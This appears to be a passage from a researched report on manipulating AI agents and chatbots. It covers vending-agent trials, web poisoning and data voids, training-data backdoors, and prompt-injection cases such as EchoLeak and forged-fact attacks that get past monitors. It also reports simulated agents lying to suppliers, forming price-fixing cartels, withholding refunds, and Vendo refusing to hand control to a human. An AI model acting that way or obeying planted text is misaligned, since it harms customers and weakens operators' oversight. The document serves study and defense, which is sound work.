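This is a better result than the Journal's, but the test may have been easier. The letter seems to have supported a request for goods that Vendo would have refused to buy for anyone, and the first Claudius had also turned down sensitive orders. A forged memo about prices would have been closer to the Journal's test. Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That is a reasonable answer to a customer, but it doesn't show whether Andon Labs could have stopped Vendo. Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. When it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the conference.

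Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius, now on a newer Sonnet model, quoted prices that were too low less often and needed less policing by Seymour Cash. But newer models have not always resisted fraud better. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business for a year and some suppliers are fraudulent. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on an overpriced "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

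On the other hand, Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.6 had promised a simulated customer a refund and never paid it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote and, in other simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, but invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Such an agent might be harder to talk into giveaways, but its operator could be held responsible for how it treats customers.

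Simulated customers only partly predict how real ones behave. Andon Labs had expected Claudius to choose snacks based on sales figures, and did not foresee that people would use it to order strange specialty items.

Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a full-sized store in San Francisco. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September 2026 the balance had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna had fired an employee for offenses that included charging snacks to the store's card, but the reports attribute the losses to weak sales. The shop stocked little that people wanted, and its revenue fell far short of the cost of running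 the model.

### How far the results apply to a real shop

Many customers in these trials wanted the shop to fail. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day to fool the agent at each site, and it accepts that this makes the trials less realistic. An ordinary shop would face fewer attempts, and its customers would risk a ban or a criminal charge. The trials therefore can't measure how much an AI shopkeeper would lose in normal business, but they do show that people with no special access can find a working trick within days.

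The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Hardly anyone would write dozens of messages to get free snacks except for fun, so a real vending machine might never face such an effort. If the agent controlled a large budget, thieves would have good reason to try harder, but so would the operator to pay for stronger defenses.

Human approval stopped the $5 MacBooks. In the newsroom's first week, Stern had to approve purchases, but the PlayStation still arrived, presumably because the exercise was meant to show what would happen. Approval also covered only purchases, so Claudius could still set prices itself and give away the stock without anyone signing off.

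Customers could influence what Claudius bought and charged, but they never gained control of the whole business. Anthropic's staff could remove an impostor chief executive, and Andon Labs shut Claudius down when the newsroom trial ended. The operators kept control because they were watching closely. A company that used such an agent to save on staff might not notice a problem until it had lost its stock.

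None of the trials included a human shopkeeper for comparison. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that people resist manipulation through a combination of general instincts, social learning and training for the situation, which keeps even an overworked fast-food employee from handing over the cash drawer. Claudius had no special training as a shopkeeper. Petersson said in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine, but told Latent Space that models were still far worse than a person would be at running the simulated business. The human score in that comparison is Andon Labs' own estimate. A fairer test would have a newly hired clerk serve the same 70 journalists through the same Slack account, and compare how much the clerk and Claudius each gave away.

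## Chatbots that repeat invented facts from the web

Claudius could not check whether what its customers typed was true, and a chatbot that answers questions from the web has the same difficulty with web pages. Someone who wants to mislead the chatbot's users can publish a false page and wait for the chatbot to repeat it, without talking to it.

Web text can reach a chatbot's answer through live search or through the model's training text. In live search, software around the model turns the user's question into search queries, fetches pages or short extracts from them, and adds this text to the context window with the question. The model then writes an answer from it, usually with links. The weights don't change, so a new page can affect answers within hours and stops affecting them once the search engine drops it. Developers collect much of the training text from the web long before a model's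 release. A false claim in this text can outlast the page it came from, and the answer has no link to show its origin.

### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated the claim too. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo says it may have been slower to pick up the page.

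The topic helped the hoax because hardly anyone had written about journalists eating hot dogs. Germain's page was probably almost the only relevant text the search could find, so the model had little to compare it with. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Germain points out in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a false page about Plato's main ideas would have to compete with a huge number of sources that agree with each other. A rival hoax failed once the gap had begun to fill. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming first place, but the AI answer still named Germain. By then, several blog posts and a BBC article had mentioned his claim, although the BBC article called it false.

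The answers soon changed. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and described Germain's title as fake only after further questions. The correction may have covered little beyond the hot-dog claim. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. When the host of Scientific American's podcast searched for it after the BBC story came out, AI Overviews described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

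Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain's examples include a cannabis brand that got AI answers to falsely describe its gummies as free from side effects. Answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts came straight from press releases for the companies they recommended.

### Adding a sentence to a popular page

It is harder to get a new page into the search results for a popular topic, but an attacker can add a sentence to a page that already ranks highly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems that run many searches for each question and write a long report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved belonged to sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the same few pages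 kept coming up. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

The researchers then planted text in search results before they reached the system, leaving the live web unchanged. In one run they added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant to an extract from a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The finished report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. Across topics, when the search returned the altered extract, as few as 13 words on one page put the invented name into 38% to 51% of reports. The rate was still 30% to 53% when the systems read whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the content.

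The attack was less effective in other tests. Across 460 questions about high-risk dietary supplements, altering one page led the reports to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. On a real site, moderators might also delete the comment before any AI system read it. Zhang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's or Google's research products without planting falsehoods on the live web. However, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports on the same questions were to user-written pages.

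Every defense tested had a drawback. Leaving out all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse. Automatic checks for suspicious text were unreliable, which is unsurprising because a paid restaurant tip can have exactly the same wording as a sincere one.

### Paid recommendations in China

Writing web content so that AI systems will cite it is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Some of it is harmless, but on March 15, 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how easily people can abuse it. An industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider then used commercial software to write more than ten fake articles about it (Caixin Global, 2026). A popular chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 within hours, and several did three days later (China Media Project, 2026). Three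 months of such a service costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). Chinese media call this "AI poisoning", but the speed of the result suggests that the chatbots found the articles through live search rather than learning them in training.

The Apollo-9 had no competition for its name and no bad reviews. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a real network to find out how far paid articles reach into ordinary answers. They bought two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, noted which accounts published them, and looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The 1,985 they analyzed had published 466,357 apparent advertisements, mostly for ordinary goods and services. On one platform, Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so the articles can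 hardly have been meant for those followers.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants the kinds of buyers' questions that the articles were written to answer. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% were written by accounts in the network. The share was 20% under a broader count that added copies on other sites and every page naming the client, including some genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share under the narrower count, at 18%, and relied heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT's share was zero under the narrower count and 16% under the broader one. However, the researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini using older models offered to programmers, so the consumer products may behave differently.

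The size of the network is also uncertain, because the two purchased articles are the only ones known to be paid for. A person checked 72 accounts by hand and found that the researchers' rule had accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network and five of the seven that didn't. Seven accounts are too few for a reliable error rate, but some of those counted as part of the network may well not belong to it.

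It is less clear whether the advertising works. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. Answers were much more likely to name a client when a cited page did (59% against 15%), but the same pattern would appear if the brand were already popular.

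One campaign seems to have had a more direct effect. The network published 1,185 articles naming a client that makes bicycles, and many of them called it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, while AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The network also published articles defending a stock-advice client, but 19 of 25 answers about whether that client was reliable mentioned that regulators had penalized it, which was on public record.

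### Russian propaganda and data voids

Governments have a motive to do the same with political claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on Pravda, a network of 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Another group, the American Sunlight Project, had already warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

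Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that such grooming was working. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The researchers suggest that chatbots refer to these sites because credible outlets have published little on the claim in question.

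*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a higher figure. Odessa Journal reports that about 18% of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, ranging from just over 10% for neutral questions to roughly 25% for openly manipulative ones. But this count includes the well-known Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, and an answer can cite them without endorsing them.

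The two explanations are compatible, since flooding the web should work best where there is little else to find. Blocking one network leaves a shortage of reliable information that the next one can exploit, so publishing reliable articles on the same claims helps as a remedy. Both studies looked at chatbots' answers, which give little indication of how much propaganda has entered the training data.

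### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text travels from the web into a language model. In early 2024 her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and discolored eyelids from the blue light of screens. They published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work that has not been peer reviewed.

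The papers contained many signs that they were fake, as Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the university and its city don't exist. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The team thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and credited funding to the Lord of the Rings.

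By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, which makes the mistake easier to make. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

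She had meant the chatbots to pick up the material in training, through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that developers use as training data. But the first answers came within a few months of publication, which is little time for a developer to collect text, train a model and release it. Live search more likely explains at least some of them, particularly those from Copilot, which Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. Later answers could have come from training data or live search.

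A peer-reviewed paper then cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the paper gave the invented disease more weight in chatbots' answers. The journal retracted it in March 2026. When Nature retested chatbots for its report on the experiment, their answers were inconsistent. A search for the disease now also finds many articles about the hoax.

### Poisoned training data

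Neither hoax shows how much false text it takes to change a model through training alone. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for one kind of data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered only by a particular phrase in the prompt. Their poisoned documents paired the phrase with random words, so that a model trained on them would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

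Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they gave larger models proportionally more clean text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the study, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length as those in the study. The 250 documents totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data.

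These were small laboratory models, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a leading commercial one. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

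A false fact might also be harder to plant than a trigger, though the study didn't test this. The poisoned documents fill a data void, because almost nothing else in the training data contains the trigger phrase, whereas a false claim about a well-known drug would compete with thousands of accurate pages.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem is getting chosen text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect, so getting text included may not be very hard.

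### What the companies have done

On May 15, 2026, Google revised its spam policy to state that it covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. The revision added no new rules, as PPC Land (2026) notes, but it made clear that a site can lose its place in Google's results for such attempts as well as for ordinary spam. A spam update followed in June.

Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites work by Zhang and colleagues as a reason for doubt about enforcement. Google can remove a site that exists only to deceive, but it can't reasonably remove Reddit over one planted comment, so it has to rely on Reddit's moderators to find the comment. One supplement forum changed its moderation practices after early publicity about the research.

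Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. OpenAI and Anthropic would not discuss their defenses for a later BBC investigation, according to India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. Researchers had noticed chatbots adding warnings and skipping some questionable sites, but without figures from the companies it's hard to tell how much this helps.

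Chinese regulators began a campaign against the misuse of AI after the CCTV broadcast, and later named malicious GEO as one of its targets. Tang and colleagues found that ranked lists, the format shown on television, fell from 50% of the network's Bilibili advertisements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. But the number of accounts publishing advertisements each month didn't fall, and articles framed as answers to buyers' questions became more common. The researchers recommend looking for coordinated accounts rather than suspicious wording, and treating everything from one group of accounts as a single source, so that fifty copies of an advertisement count as one recommendation.

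### Older search spam and human readers

People have manipulated search engines for decades, typically by building networks of sites that link to each other or by hacking respectable sites to insert links. AI search benefits from the defenses search engines developed in response. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search systems filter out these older techniques, but text aimed at the language model still reaches the model. In a controlled test in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), such text increased how often AI systems recommended a fictitious camera, from 34.0% to 59.4%. Vendors of generative engine optimization (GEO) also don't have to build up a site's reputation, because they can publish on platforms that the search engine already trusts.

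Search results leave more of the judgment to the reader than a chatbot's answer does. Someone who clicked on Germain's page would see that he had ranked himself first on his own website. A chatbot repeats the claim in its own words, and although it may include a link, Germain says people seldom follow it.

People can be fooled too. Researchers cited bixonimania, and a journal's reviewers accepted the citation, although reading the source would have shown that the condition was invented. None of these experiments gave the same pages to human readers, so they don't show that a chatbot is easier to fool than a person in a hurry. But a false claim reaches more people through a chatbot, which can repeat it to everyone who asks. Those people can still check the answer before acting on it, but this safeguard is lost when an AI agent reads planted text and acts on it directly.

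## AI agents hijacked by text they read

An agent that reads email may also be able to send it, and one that looks up products may be able to buy them. Anyone who can get text in front of such an agent can try to control what it does next. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction or a trusted fact. Unlike the journalists in the newsroom shop case, the attacker doesn't have to chat with the agent.

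### One stream of text

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might look up a customer by building a database command that included whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who typed part of a command instead of a name could get the database to run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then only compares the text with its records, even if the text looks like a command.

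A language model receives the operator's rules and a stranger's email in the same sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for data. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow instructions in only some of them. This makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions, but nothing in the software enforces the boundary. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, traces prompt injection to this shared channel. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 284 attacks on agents from 98 sources, lists confusion between instructions and data as the first of its recurring patterns.

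The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *SPA* describes an agent that carries out its user's plan exactly but takes the account number for a bank transfer from text the attacker controls.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential information by sending a single email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

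The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. Microsoft checked incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognize prompt injections, but the researchers phrased the instructions as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the attacker's email along with internal documents, and puts all of it into the model's context window. The model then follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information it has and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.

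The attacker still had to get the information out of the company, and Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would have had to click a link, so the instructions made Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's browser would try to load automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it delivered the stolen information to the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

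Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden text in an email could make the tool search the user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers could have missed it.

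Most of the EchoLeak chain consisted of ordinary web software behaving in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, which Microsoft could fix. Its fixes reportedly included removing the unusual links and giving customers a way to keep outside messages away from Copilot. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is much harder to fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw through which an email could also lead to a leak, although the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

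### Forged facts

By 2026, developers had trained their models to ignore most planted instructions of the familiar kind. That July, Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) that planted facts still got past this training. They call this agent data injection.

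An agent receives an email as a record with labeled fields, separated by punctuation. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent has reason to trust, and the sender writes the body. An ordinary program reads the punctuation by strict rules, so nothing in the body can turn into a new sender, but a language model infers the structure from how the text looks. If the body contains text that resembles this punctuation, the model may mistake part of the body for a second email from a colleague. Inexact imitations have often worked, even with characters that a strict program would treat as plain text.

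A forged order makes the agent abandon the user's task for the attacker's. If the attacker forges a fact instead, the agent continues the user's task using false information, so a monitor that checks whether the agent is still doing its job detects nothing wrong.

Choi and colleagues built three attacks on released products. In the first, an agent is summarizing product reviews, and one review contains text that imitates the listing for a "Read More" button. The fake button has the same identification number as the page's real "Buy Now" button, so when the agent tries to read more reviews, it buys the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which all number the items on a page in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which uses random identifiers.

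The other two attacks worked on the programming assistants Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, a stranger's comment on a public software project appears to come from the project's maintainer, and an assistant told to apply the maintainer's fix runs the stranger's command. In the other, a malicious change proposed to the software comes with a forged record of a code check. The assistant treats the check as one it has already done and accepts the change.

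Most of these products ask the user before they act. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but didn't name the button. The programming assistants explained what they were about to do, but their explanations relied on the forged fact and so looked sensible. A user could have caught the trick by checking the original page, but people use agents to avoid that work. Human approval had stopped an office vending agent from selling $5 MacBooks because the price was obviously absurd. Approval prompts would help more if they took their details from a source the attacker can't change. For example, web agents keep an internal list of the real buttons, which Claude in Chrome could have used to show the user that the button was labeled "Buy Now".

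The researchers also tested forged facts on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forgeries succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time when the models answered questions about structured records such as emails and calendars, and 33.3% to 100% of the time with web pages. In simulated office work, 49.1% of 108 forged-fact attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-5.2, compared with only 0.2% of 935 forged orders. This gap may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because the forged orders came from an existing public test and developers have had time to prepare for attacks of that kind.

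The attacker must know the format in which the agent receives its data. This is easy to find out for software that runs on the attacker's own computer and harder for a cloud service. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but that the team had not heard of any fix, released or planned. Nobody has reported criminals using the attack.

### Planted instructions on the open web

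In April 2026, two companies published the results of searching the web for instructions planted for AI systems. Google searched Common Crawl, a web archive also used for training data, for well-known phrases telling an AI system to disregard its instructions. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Many matches were articles explaining prompt injection. The genuine cases were mostly pranks, requests about how to summarize a page, attempts to promote a business, and efforts to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files from the user's computer.

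Google repeated the search on several monthly snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from a small base. Most of the cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It expects the scale and sophistication of the attacks to grow, since agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

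The security company Forcepoint described ten cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The most alarming is a hidden note with full directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, aimed at agents that can make payments. Another page asks for a poem about corn. Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organized tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would also produce similar wording. One case mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been an exercise. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages and names no victims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor a second company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

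Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had written 81% of these instructions into their own pages. With two other sources included, the researchers confirmed about 15,400 instructions, 95% of which followed 54 templates. The most common template is a request for random numbers.

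Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, making hidden comments distinguishable from the main article, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

All of these searches relied on familiar phrases. The EchoLeak email was worded to avoid such phrases and get past Microsoft's classifier, and it would have sat in a private mailbox that no web archive covers. The searches are good evidence that attacks on the open web are still mostly amateurish, but weak evidence about attacks aimed at a particular company.

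### How often skilled attackers succeed

Competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. Each attempt placed text in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user.

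The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. They succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with similar scores on a hard science test could differ widely in vulnerability, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services (4.8%) than against agents writing code (2.5%).

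Because of the concealment requirement, these rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those didn't count because its final message failed the concealment test. On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

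The failures were also spread unevenly. In about 12,000 attempts, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. But the attacks that did beat it were unusually transferable, as 44 of them worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks, in which the text said the agent was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios.

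The models in the competition are now about a year old or older, and Gray Swan plans to keep testing new ones. It relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Training models on attacks

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model that keeps learning as they improve. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human testers did so in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. These figures are shares of scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the competition's rates per attempt. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office that ran on Andon Labs' software. GPT-Red cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive new product at the same price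 and canceled another customer's order.

The training has greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeed. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one of GPT-Red's methods, which imitates the model's own reasoning, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red put directly into its prompt, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability. But according to The Decoder, about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded.

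Training a model on more successful attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) compared two automated attackers. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, one attacker succeeded in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and the other in 33.39%. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the first attacker's 7,132 successful injections and another on the second's 4,282, then tested both copies with attacks they hadn't seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the first copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the second in 11.

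Training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons across two small models and two training methods. The weaker copy of Qwen3-4B was still an improvement, because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model in all 40 tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

He and his colleagues think the successful attacker had mostly reworded a few tricks, such as announcing that the user's task was finished. Both attackers were rewarded for variety, but this was measured by differences in wording, which irrelevant text or a change of capital letters can produce. In the researchers' own system, PIPETTE, another model sorts attacks by technique, and the attacker earns more for a technique it hasn't used before. Across three models, attackers given about 250 tries per task then hijacked the trained agents in 0% to 10%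 of the tasks.

PIPETTE also addresses a common side effect of training, in which agents learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before conventional training and between 15% and 30% afterward. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE than before. The models and the test were small, and attackers will presumably develop techniques that PIPETTE never found.

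### Filters and limits on permissions

A filter is meant to catch planted text before the model reads it. The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is nearly worthless for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that get through and needs only one success to steal the data. In Choi and colleagues' test, the filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught only 34.9% of the forged orders and none of the forged facts. Filters can also block emails that the user needs.

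Choi and colleagues tried several other defenses against forged facts, all with an agent built on GPT-5.2.

| Defense | How it works | Forged-fact attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted orders in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks that each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
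| IsolateGPT | The agent makes its plan before reading outside text | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds an unpredictable tag to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without data tracking | The model that chooses actions never reads outside text directly | 25.0% |
| Progent | Rules outside the model restrict which actions the agent may take | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | Software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks unsafe uses | 0% |

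Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% with no added defense to 36.5%. With random labels or Progent, the agent completed more than 80%, but at least a fifth of the attacks still worked. Better designs may reduce the loss in completed tasks. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a version for groups of agents that stopped every attack in one test. In another, it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than a system in which each agent had its own safeguards. That comparison doesn't count any tasks lost to the individual safeguards.

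Operators can also limit what a successful attack achieves. EchoLeak worked because Copilot could read private data, was exposed to text from strangers, and could send information out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. A company could keep outside email away from an assistant that reads confidential files, or let that assistant contact only a short list of addresses. But many useful tasks, such as answering a customer's question from internal records, need all three.

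NVIDIA has an internal team that attacks the company's own systems to find flaws. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the team reports that people routinely get around both written instructions to the model and second models acting as judges. It advises giving an agent no more access than its user has, running its code in an isolated environment, blocking outgoing connections by default and keeping passwords out of its reach. This advice comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, but these limits still hold after the model has been fooled.

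Blocking outgoing connections does not stop the forged "Buy Now" button attack, because it uses no private data and sends nothing to the attacker. An agent that can spend money or delete files also needs limits on those actions, such as a spending cap in the payment software.

### Permanent weakness or manageable risk

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. It said defenders can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful. The prevailing opinion among security researchers is similar, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, partly agrees, writing in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach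 to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on".

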